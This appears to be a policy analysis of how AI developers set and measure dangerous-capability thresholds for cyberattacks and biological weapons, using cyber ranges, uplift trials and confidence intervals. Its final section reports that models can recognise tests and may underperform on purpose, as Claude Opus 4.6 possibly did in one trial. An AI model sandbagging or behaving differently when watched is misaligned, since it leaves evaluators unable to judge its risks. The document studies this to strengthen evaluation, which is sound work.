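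This answers only part of the objection. Nearly all of the remaining $18.25 billion comes from multiplying by the 60 per cent success rate, which is based on a simulated network with no defenders. With the researchers' other estimate of 8.4 per cent, the remainder is roughly $2.8 billion, and defenders would need to prevent about two-thirds of it to bring public access below $1 billion. The researchers concede that they would have to argue the case again if AI also helped defenders against attacks on large firms, and they call for a matching model of the benefits to defence.

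### Picking a test

The calculation gives little indication of where hacking skill becomes dangerous, but a threshold still needs a test of that skill. Anterola and colleagues take three criteria for a good test from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The best models must not already score near the maximum, or the test can't measure further progress. Other researchers must have repeated the test independently. The test must also measure something directly relevant to a real attack.

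Most public tests fail at least one of these. The best models score about 93 per cent on Cybench, a set of self-contained hacking puzzles, so it has little room left to measure improvement. BountyBench is harder, and no model solves more than 5 of 47 tasks at the first try, but it covers only one phase of an attack. CyberGym is a promising candidate because it uses 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws and the best result on the full set is about 20 per cent. OpenAI runs its own version on a selection of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 scores 81.8 per cent on that version. A test score is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer says which version it ran.

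The researchers choose a cyber range called The Last Ones. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built it because puzzles test one skill at a time, while a real intruder has to carry out dozens of steps across many machines. The range simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert many hours or longer. It meets the criterion of relevance better than the alternatives, but does not fully meet that of independent replication because AISI has produced most of the results.

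| Model | Released | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | August 2024 | 1.7, on a smaller budget | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
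| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview was smaller at first. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's early results as two completions in ten attempts for GPT-5.5 and three in ten for Mythos Preview. AISI's later result of six in ten came from a newer version of Mythos Preview, though Anterola and colleagues treat it as a more recent measurement of the same model. GPT-5.5 completed three in ten in the same round of tests. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

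The Last Ones is much easier to complete than an attack on a real, defended network such as a bank's. The simulated network is small, and the model starts with a foothold inside it. AISI also notes that there are no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. OpenAI's High threshold refers to whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and an undefended network hardly qualifies. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Mythos Preview meets the High definition. Better evidence for their conclusion is the model's discovery of a previously unknown flaw in FreeBSD, a real operating system, because automated discovery and exploitation of flaws is the other way to reach High.

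### Why any completion counts

The lowest threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose requires a developer to strengthen its safeguards once a model completes all 32 steps of the range in any one attempt. The number of attempts is fixed in advance, and each has a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Every model uses the same supporting software. The rule must specify the budget because models get further with more computing.

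The researchers considered a percentage, such as a success rate above 5 per cent, but rejected it because someone would have to defend choosing 5 rather than 3 or 10. The step from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding is easier to defend. No model released before 2026 had completed the range, so they see the first completion as a real change in what AI can do. It also came around the time OpenAI and AISI separately concluded that models had reached a significant level of ability.

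Under a rule like this, Larch's developer would not have had to argue over whether three successes in twenty were enough, because the first success would have settled the question. The rule also fits the way a company would use the result, since an intruder who fails nine times and succeeds once still gets in, at least where nobody is watching for the failures.

But the rule still depends on arbitrary choices of budget and number of attempts. A model that never succeeds in ten attempts might succeed in a hundred. The rule is also meant to prevent one lucky run from deciding the matter, so it requires the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero. With the type of interval chosen, however, one success is always enough to meet that requirement. In practice the threshold is therefore a single success, which is simpler than the rule as described and probably no worse.

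The consequence of reaching the threshold is also modest, since the company would need stronger safeguards but would still make its own decision about release. The researchers base the threshold on the change from no completions to some, so they say it would stand even if all their dollar figures were wrong. This is important because those figures depend little on the range. The calculation does show why release conditions matter, since the same model can be far above the reference with public access and below it when only vetted customers have access.

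A shared threshold would have treated GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview alike in April 2026. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and introduced the safeguards that its policy requires. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic decided on its response after seeing the model, and could have chosen a weaker one. No authority could have required more, because SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for missing a shared standard.

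### Does the line still matter once leading models have passed it?

Completing The Last Ones is no longer a new result for the leading companies. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, as a modest improvement on its predecessor in cyber tests. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, runs its own simulated network attacks, which are separate from AISI's range. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success on these attacks of 94 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 100 per cent for Astra. A threshold that every new leading model passes can still impose a permanent minimum of safeguards, but a company can't use it to judge when that minimum is no longer enough.

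Anterola and colleagues foresaw this and proposed further thresholds above the first. One would cover models that discover unknown flaws by themselves, and the top one would cover models that can break into well-protected targets from start to finish. They think AI has already passed the discovery threshold for open-source software, where one system of cooperating AI agents found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws. They would track models' ability to find flaws separately from their ability to exploit them, because the two improve at different rates. They offer no test for the top threshold as definite as completing The Last Ones.

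A test range with working alarms and defenders trying to remove the intruder would be worth building, because it would measure an ability that the best human intruders have and the leading models still lack. Irregular found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in various targets, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one. Astra also succeeded in only about half of the tasks that required it to evade detection, hardly better than the previous model. With such a test, a developer could set a threshold for this ability before its models acquired it.

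The lower threshold is now more useful for developers that trail the leaders, especially those that publish their models' weights. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the leading models, and the gap has since narrowed. If open-weight models took that long to match the April 2026 models, they would begin to complete the range between October 2026 and February 2027, though AISI cautions that the earlier pattern may not hold for jumps as large as those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. These developers cannot take back a model once they have published it, so the first full completion is most useful to them as a warning before release.

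## How is a biological threshold chosen?

Nobody can test a model's help with biological weapons from start to finish, because a complete test would mean making one. Unlike cyberattacks, biological attacks have also left almost no record to learn from. Developers have to estimate how much a model helps from exam questions, expert opinion and experiments on safer tasks, and they have to decide in advance how much help would worry them.

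### Novices with known agents, experts with new ones

A biological threshold usually specifies who the model would help, what they would make, and how much help is too much. Lower thresholds cover people with basic scientific training who want to make a weapon from a known agent, while higher ones mainly cover experts who want to create something new.

Anthropic's newest wording dates from July 2026 and Google DeepMind's from April. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with new laws in California and the European Union. The framework repeats the High and Critical thresholds of OpenAI's older policy under the names Tier 2 and Tier 3.

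| Company | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Take the place of a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need in order to develop and use a new weapon |
| OpenAI | Give novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without human help when connected to laboratory equipment |
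| Google DeepMind | Give people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI | None |

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a Frontier Model Forum brief based on member companies' policies as of May 2025, describes the lower thresholds as slight variations on the idea that a model should not significantly enable people with limited expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. The brief acknowledges that nobody has defined "significant", "meaningful" or "material", so each company uses its own judgement.

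OpenAI's examples show how fine a distinction that judgement can require. A Tier 1 model, which gives little cause for concern, can give step-by-step guidance and troubleshoot common failures. A Tier 2 model gives help similar to a conversation with a specialist and enables "accurate and successful troubleshooting". OpenAI does not define the point at which ordinary troubleshooting becomes expert troubleshooting.

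The baselines differ too, and the same model seems to give less help when it is compared with a later baseline. Anthropic used to compare its models with the online resources available in 2023, and assumed that the attackers had funding and up to a year to work. It no longer gives a baseline for its lower threshold.

The upper thresholds have less in common. Anthropic's concerns a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and lacks only one of the few hundred people in the world who could lead the work. The weapon would have to be able to do at least as much harm as COVID-19. OpenAI's threshold can also be met without an expert. A model that ran a laboratory by itself and produced a known, regulated agent would reach OpenAI's top tier but could remain below Anthropic's upper threshold, because the agent would not be new. DeepMind's only critical level refers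 to people with low to medium resources, so it may not cover help to a well-funded team.

All three companies' thresholds also cover chemical weapons, and OpenAI and DeepMind include radiological and nuclear weapons in the same category. In practice, the testing is mostly biological. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight companies' tests, records no chemical evaluation for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI prioritizes biology because it considers the potential harm greater, and notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside classified settings.

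### Why the stages multiply

To decide how much help from a model is too much, a developer needs to understand roughly how that help could lead to harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses the same formula that Anterola and colleagues use for cyberattacks, but counts casualties instead of dollars. It focuses on one part of the formula, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and divides the attempt into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection.

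An attacker has to get through every stage, so the chances multiply. If half of all attackers pass the first stage and a tenth of those pass the second, one in twenty passes both. The chance at each stage is the chance for someone who has already passed the earlier ones, because a team skilled enough for one piece of laboratory work is more likely than most to manage the next.

Here is an invented example with only three stages. Suppose an attacker without AI has a 30 per cent chance of making a workable plan, a 1 per cent chance of then obtaining the materials, and a 10 per cent chance of completing everything after that.

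| Situation | Planning, % | Materials, % | The rest, % | Successes in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| AI helps with planning | 90 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| AI helps with planning, and there are four ways to get the materials | 90 | 3.9 | 10 | 35 |
| AI helps with planning and materials | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |

In the second row, the model turns a poor planner into a very good one, but 9,991 in 10,000 attempts still fail because hardly anyone can get the materials. This is the usual argument that a chatbot with extensive biological knowledge is less dangerous than it seems.

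This is less reassuring than it first appears, because the total has still tripled. If each success killed 100,000 people, the six extra successes in 10,000 attempts would add an average of 60 deaths per attempt. Whether that increase is small depends on how many people try, which nobody knows.

Alternative routes weaken it further. An attacker who can't get the materials one way may be able to get them another way, and only one has to work. If four independent routes each have a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 per cent (third row of the table). Anterola and colleagues think that acquiring the materials and delivering the weapon both have such alternatives. A risk model that gives each of those stages a single small probability will therefore understate the danger.

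AI may also begin to help with the physical stages. Anterola and colleagues list recent systems that help non-specialists design experiments, or that guide laboratory work in real time through smart glasses and robots. Some researchers already dispute that hands-on skill is much of a barrier. None of this work demonstrates a complete weapon, but it suggests that a developer who relies on success at some stage being unlikely should keep checking that it still is.

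### What the evidence measures

A written test with a human baseline is the least expensive evidence to gather. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a model answers hard questions about problems in virology laboratories, which require practical knowledge that textbooks tend to leave out. Expert virologists score about 22 per cent on questions in their own fields, while the best models scored about 52 per cent in April 2026. Models do so well on an older set of long-form questions about biological threats that the questions no longer distinguish one model from another.

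A score like this doesn't measure how much more likely a catastrophe has become, but informed people can try to estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed biologists and people with excellent forecasting records about the yearly risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe, defined as more than 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. The biologists' median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising fivefold to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of experts on the virology test. The forecasters' estimate rose from 0.38 to 0.7 per cent, not quite double, under the same condition.

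Developers also use expert red-teaming, in which specialists work with the model and judge how much it would help an attacker. Unlike in a written test, the specialists can follow up on a surprising answer. But there are few such specialists, and one red-team exercise for Claude Opus 4 relied on a single expert.

Uplift trials come closest to testing whether a model has reached one of the lower thresholds. RAND, an American research institute, ran an early one in 2024. Teams planned an attack with or without a language model, and specialists judged whether the plans were viable. The trial found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two sets of plans.

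In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, participants drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those with the model scored 2.53 times as much. This was well below the fivefold uplift that Anthropic had judged would mean significant extra risk, but the company still could not rule out that the model was dangerous. Epoch AI found the fivefold figure confusing, since five times 25 per cent is 125 per cent. If full marks are 100 per cent, no model could have reached the threshold. A threshold stated as a ratio also becomes harder to reach as the control group's score rises, regardless of the model's capability.

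In another series of trials, Anthropic measured how much its models improved the scores of laboratory protocols. It had set the limit in advance at a twofold improvement. Anterola and colleagues present these results alongside the virology scores.

| Model | Released | Virology test, % | Trial or expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | About 35 | 1.82 times the protocol score |
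| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 41 | Expert red-teaming, no ratio |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 38 | 1.97 times the protocol score |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 42 | Slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | About 52 | "Modest" uplift |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Not reported | No plan both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed |

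The test scores have mostly risen, but the trial results have not risen steadily. Opus 4.5's result was just under the limit of two, and Opus 4.6's seemed to be lower. Anterola and colleagues warn against reading much into either change, since the samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals. Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the trial as a test and held back, in which case the drop is weak evidence about its ability.

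The stage model helps to explain why the two studies that CSIS describes came out differently. Writing a protocol is a task of information, whereas the participants in the physical laboratory had to do the work with their hands. (The first study's figure of 4.7 times refers to odds, not chances. If one person in ten could write the protocol without AI, 4.7 times the odds would mean about one in three with it.)

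The laboratory trial found no significant effect, but AI may still have had an effect that the trial was too small to detect. Suppose that its 153 participants had been in two equal groups, and that one person in twenty could finish the procedure without AI and one in ten with it. We would then expect about four successes without AI and eight with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. A trial of this size can rule out a huge effect on a rare success, but it could miss a doubling, which is the amount of uplift that Anthropic chose as its limit.

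Laboratory trials also use safer tasks and ordinary volunteers, who may be less determined than a terrorist group and will certainly have less time. Expert uplift is even harder to study because there are few suitable experts. Most trials so far have tested novices, so the upper thresholds have the least evidence behind them. One exception is a test of biological sequence design, in which Mythos Preview outscored three-quarters of the human participants. Anthropic considers such a score necessary but not sufficient for the upper threshold.

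No single result is enough to decide whether a model has reached a biological threshold, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends judging a model on several kinds of evidence together. OpenAI says its routine tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. Both positions are reasonable, but they depend heavily on the judgment of the people who weigh the evidence, so two companies could get the same results from the same tests and disagree about what they show.

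### Why nobody has a number

Anterola and colleagues estimated every term of their formula for cyberattacks, though often by guessing. For biology, they don't estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success or the casualties. Sophisticated modern biological attacks are so rare that their base rate is effectively zero, and there is no simulated equivalent of AISI's network in which a model could attempt a whole attack. Guesses about phishing can eventually be checked against crime figures. Experts can estimate the chance that a hypothetical novice would pass a given stage of a biological attack, but Anterola and colleagues point out that nobody can check those estimates against attacks that have never happened.

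The researchers say what evidence they would need. One missing item is a test that the best models have not already mastered, that researchers outside one company accept, and that covers the full chain. The virology test meets the first two conditions but covers only part of the laboratory work. Anthropic's uplift trials cover most of the chain, but other researchers can't repeat them. No indicator on the researchers' list specifically covers delivery, although the reassuring version of the argument depends on delivery being difficult.

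There are also no expert estimates, accepted across companies, of how much AI helps at each stage compared with an explicit baseline. RAND's trial had a baseline but scored whole plans, so it can't show which stage the model made easier. A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem for the EU.

A threshold could be based on those estimates. Experts give a range for each stage, and a computer repeatedly draws a value from each range and multiplies the values together. The model reaches the threshold if an attacker's chance of success grows by more than a preset factor, such as two, in at least a tenth of the simulations. This is fairly cautious, because a model could reach the threshold even if most simulations showed a smaller increase.

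Anterola and colleagues add that the help must be concentrated at the difficult stages, such as obtaining materials and delivering the weapon. Without such a condition, a model could reach the threshold by helping with planning alone, because doubling the chance of success at any stage doubles the overall chance. But the condition also means that a model could triple the number of successful attacks, as in the invented example, and stay below the threshold.

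The researchers built their proposal around mass-casualty attacks, so a threshold at that scale would miss smaller attacks that SB 53 already covers, down to just over 50 deaths.

Anterola and colleagues were right to leave out a biological figure. Their cyber figures are shaky, but anyone with better data can correct them. A biological figure would have looked just as precise in a table, and people would have quoted it.

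### When many models fit the words

A threshold without a number depends on its wording, and in April 2026 Anthropic found that its own wording did not work. Its upper threshold then covered any model that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make and use weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes like COVID-19. According to Anterola and colleagues, the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 acknowledges that if this language is taken "at face value", Opus 4.7 and "many models already" provide significant help of that kind.

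Anthropic argued that a literal reading of its upper threshold, under which many models would have reached it, did not match the risks that the policy was meant to address. It judged that Opus 4.7 had not reached the threshold and said it would probably revise the text. It also found the lower threshold too vague to judge with confidence whether a model had reached it.

In May, Anthropic revised the threshold to ask whether the model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, from design to deployment, instead of whether it gives significant help. Anthropic describes this as a clarification and not a substantive change, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents.

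That is hard to accept based on the wording. A model that saves an expert team months of work has helped it significantly without replacing its leading scientist, so it would have reached the old threshold but not the new one. The new text is stricter in another respect, because the weapon need only be as harmful as COVID-19, whereas the old text required something far worse. Anthropic's description makes more sense as an account of what the company meant all along, but outsiders cannot check that.

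The new wording is easier to test. A tester can imagine evidence that would show whether a model does the job of a particular kind of specialist, whereas "significant help" could mean many things. But Anthropic changed only the upper threshold. The lower one still depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic training, wording the company found too vague to apply with confidence.

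Gekker and colleagues advised settling disputes about a threshold while designing the test, before a model is awaiting release. Anthropic's experience suggests that this may be difficult for biology. The problem with the old wording of its threshold became obvious only when models were good enough to meet it, and by then applying that wording literally would have been burdensome.

### Would more levels help?

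The leading models are now somewhere in the wide gap between "helps novices make known weapons" and "replaces a world-leading specialist". Anthropic's Mythos 5 reached the lower threshold but, in the company's judgement, not the upper one. Anthropic still added protections against new weapons. This was prudent, but the thresholds did not require it, and another company with the same results could have chosen not to.

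One remedy is to add intermediate warning levels, because it is easier to argue that a model is below a threshold than to show that it has reached one. A developer needs evidence about every stage to show that a model has reached a threshold for the whole process, but can argue that it hasn't by pointing to a single stage where the model's help is missing or uncertain. Since nobody can ethically test the whole process, there will nearly always be such a stage, and even honest staff will tend to conclude that the model is below the threshold.

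A warning level could instead depend on a part of the process that testers can measure. Larch's developer, for instance, might decide in advance to widen its filters if volunteers using the model finished a safe laboratory task in half the usual time, or needed half as many corrections from an expert. The company could do this without claiming that Larch could produce a weapon. If it got such a result and did nothing, it would have to explain why.

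DeepMind has partly done this by adding a lower tier of thresholds in April 2026, including a "tracked" level for biological weapons. The purpose is to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model at the tracked level needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. At the critical level it also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate assessment for each level.

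Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company analyses how close the model is to the critical level. If it decides that the model is still far away, it may move the alert threshold. This is sensible if the threshold was badly placed, but it also lets the company respond to a warning by making the next one less likely.

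The objection to extra levels is that each adds another line to argue about. Anthropic gave a version of this objection in 2025, when it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level of safeguards before its models reached the level below. The company wrote that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and that pretending otherwise would add needless complexity. Under Microsoft's policy, as the Frontier Model Forum recorded it in May 2025, a model was High if it gave an expert meaningful help with a "novel" threat, and Critical if the threat was also "highly dangerous". These two levels seem hard to separate for biological weapons, because a company would probably consider any novel one highly dangerous.

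DeepMind's tracked level has the same weakness. If the problem with biological thresholds is vague wording, adding more vague terms won't solve it. Testers previously had to judge only whether harm was "severe", but now they must decide whether a risk is "material" and whether harm is "significant" or "severe".

The objection is much weaker against a warning level based on a measurement. Nobody needs to interpret "half as many corrections" if the developer has fixed the task, the volunteers and the way of counting. Such a level would be only loosely connected to a real attack, which was the main fault of fixed test scores in general, but this matters less when the consequence is mild. A false alarm does much more harm if it bans a model than if it leads a company to widen a filter, which mostly inconveniences some biologists. Anthropic accepts much of this reasoning for automated AI research,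 where it says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible. It has not yet proposed them for biology, where the final threshold is at least as hard to measure.

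## How far can a score near the threshold be trusted?

Like any measurement, a test score has some error. The error hardly matters for a model that scores far below a threshold, since even a large error would leave it well short. The Frontier Model Forum warns that closer to the threshold, a small gain on a benchmark could be a real step towards a dangerous capability. The developer then needs to know how large the error is and whether the score is probably too high or too low.

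### How many attempts are enough?

Ten failed attempts to attack a cyber range don't show that a model can't do it. A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts would still fail ten in a row about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

They do rule out a much higher rate. If the true success rate is p, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next, the model fails n attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible is the one at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

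(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, testers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its success rate is below about 26 per cent. A model with a higher rate would have had less than a one in twenty chance of failing every time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent, testers need 59 attempts without a success, or 93 if one attempt succeeds.

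| Attempts | If none succeeds, the true rate could be as high as | If one succeeds, the true rate is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 26% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 14% | 0.3% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.09% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.02% |

Doctors face the same problem with side effects that no patient has yet had. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 warning that seeing no events does not mean there is no risk. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", estimates an upper limit on the risk by dividing three by the number of attempts. It gives 5.1 per cent for 59 attempts and a slightly too cautious 30 per cent for ten.

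The last column of the table shows why one success always triggers the rule that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes for The Last Ones, the 32-step range. The rule requires only a lower bound above zero, and one success in any number of attempts, whether ten or a thousand, rules out a true success rate of zero.

The interval would matter only if the rule required a level above zero. If the lower bound had to exceed 5 per cent, for example, a model would need three successes in ten. GPT-5.5, which had two in the results OpenAI published, would have stayed below the threshold.

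The choice of bound also determines who benefits from a small sample. If a developer has to act only when testers have shown a rate above 5 per cent, it can do nothing after a test with two successes in ten attempts. If it has to act unless testers have shown a rate below 5 per cent, no ten-attempt test can clear a model. The second rule is stricter and gives the developer a reason to run enough attempts. A company that says it has ruled out a threshold claims to have met this second standard, so it should report the upper bound.

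Small samples make comparisons between models unreliable too. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent. Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten, which is consistent with a rate from 26 to 88 per cent. If the eight successes were distributed at random across the twenty attempts, one model would lead by four or more successes about one time in six. Some official testers now publish such ranges. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for instance, gives 95 per cent intervals for a Chinese model's success rate at turning known software flaws into working attacks.

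Cost is a weak reason to run only ten attempts. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. A typical successful run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 59 attempts would cost about $10,000.

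Lack of time is a better reason for making fewer than 59 attempts. The same run took about 15 hours, and the older GPT-6 Astra needed nearly 43. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). To make 59 attempts in that time, they would have to run many copies of the range at once.

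### Too small a budget

More attempts don't help if each one is too short. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded no successes whether they made 59 attempts or 5,900, and the calculation above would have given a misleadingly reassuring result.

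*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* lists no completions in 15 attempts for Claude Opus 4.5, which would put the model's true completion rate below about 18 per cent. But AISI continued only five of those runs past 10 million tokens, and the other ten had almost no chance of success. If only the five longer runs are counted, the rate could be as high as 45 per cent.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that testers from AISI and Irregular found performance on The Last Ones rose by up to 59 per cent when the budget grew from 10 to 100 million tokens, with no plateau. But in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that only three of the five models they looked at on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, probably because it was stuck. The newest, Mythos Preview,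 had also levelled off, having already completed most of the steps.

If a model's score is still rising with its token budget when the test ends, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the budget raises the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling. The same model could therefore cross a threshold with a larger budget.

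A small token budget lowers scores most on hard tasks. The number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that most resemble a real attack. AISI estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models can reliably do cyber tasks that take an expert about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to about 14 hours.

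McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets instead of at a single one. This would let a reader see whether the score had stopped rising. It would also help because no test can settle how much a real attacker would spend. A criminal group may not be able to afford 100 million tokens per attempt this year, but prices fall, and a threshold that depends on today's prices will need revising.

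Mistakes in the set-up can also make a score too high. Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router on Zero Energy let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. One standard Windows protection was also off because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. AISI still describes the results as the models' minimum abilities, since better tools or a larger budget could improve them. That is a fair description of the models' skill at solving problems, but a less convincing estimate of how often they would break into a real company.

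### What if the attacker tries again?

An attacker using a model with a 5 per cent success rate can keep trying after a failure. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The same model has a 60 per cent chance of failing every attempt in a ten-attempt test. At Zero Energy's prices, twenty attempts would cost less than $3,500.

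The figure of 64 per cent depends heavily on the attempts being independent. The chance of at least one success might be close to that across twenty companies with similar defences, but probably not across twenty attempts on one company. Suppose the model succeeds 5 per cent of the time because one network in twenty has a flaw it can exploit. On any of the other nineteen, it will fail however often it tries, and each failure may set off an alarm.

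McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones with the same total budget, and found that the benefit of separate attempts varied widely between tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the chance of at least one success rose from 42 to 61 per cent, but on the mathematics test FrontierMath it rose only from 63 to 65 per cent. Newer models generally gained less from separate attempts.

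Later attempts sometimes do better than they would if attempts were independent, because they can build on earlier progress. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made on the same target.

A developer should therefore ask what its threshold is meant to limit. A 5 per cent success rate is high if the concern is a criminal who attacks thousands of firms, because the total number of successes matters more than the rate per attempt. The first few attempts matter most if the concern is an attack on one well-guarded target.

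### Tests that have worn out or leaked

A test is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum, as on Cybench, where they score about 93 per cent. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a low threshold, but it can't show by how much, so it can't rule out that the model has also passed a higher one.

AISI has this problem with its own set of short cyber tasks. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, success rates without that limit are too high to calculate how long a task the models can handle. AISI keeps the limit so it can compare new models with old ones, although it knows the resulting scores understate what the models can do.

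New tests can also quickly become too easy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try and succeeded in all 12 of its runs. By the same arithmetic as before, 12 successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least 78 per cent. Zero Energy is already of little use for telling that model apart from a better one.

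Leaked questions inflate a score. Gekker and colleagues describe a test in which a model has to find a flaw in a piece of software. If the flaw and its solution were in the model's training data, the model can write the answer from memory, and the test no longer measures whether it could find a new flaw. A model with internet access might look the answer up. Cutting off the internet prevents that but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have internet access.

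A score that is too high makes a developer more careful with that model, but it can mislead the developer when comparing models. Suppose an older model that the developer judged safe scored 60 per cent, partly because its training data included the questions. A new model trained without them scores 55 per cent. The developer might conclude that the new model is less capable and release it with the same safeguards, even though it is more capable.

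### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how often they can. This matters because test results are less informative if a model behaves differently in use.

Developers themselves have begun to report signs that models recognise when they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs of this recognition in about 26 per cent of the problems in a standard programming test and 16 per cent of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching.

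A model may recognise a test without underperforming in it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research which found that when models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. By 2025, when models were much less capable than they are now, AISI had found that they could sometimes underperform deliberately when prompted to, but it had no evidence that they did so unprompted.

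A model's ability to recognise tests is most worrying when the test is of its intentions, because good behaviour under observation proves little. One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of this kind because the model seemed to recognise the test. In a capability test, a model could pretend to fail, but it can't pretend to complete a 32-step attack. A high score is therefore still good evidence of ability, while a low score from a model that recognises tests is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. More attempts won't help, because a model that deliberately underperforms once may do so every time. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating an unexpectedly low score as a reason to investigate, which is sensible but works only if the developer has a good idea of what score to expect.

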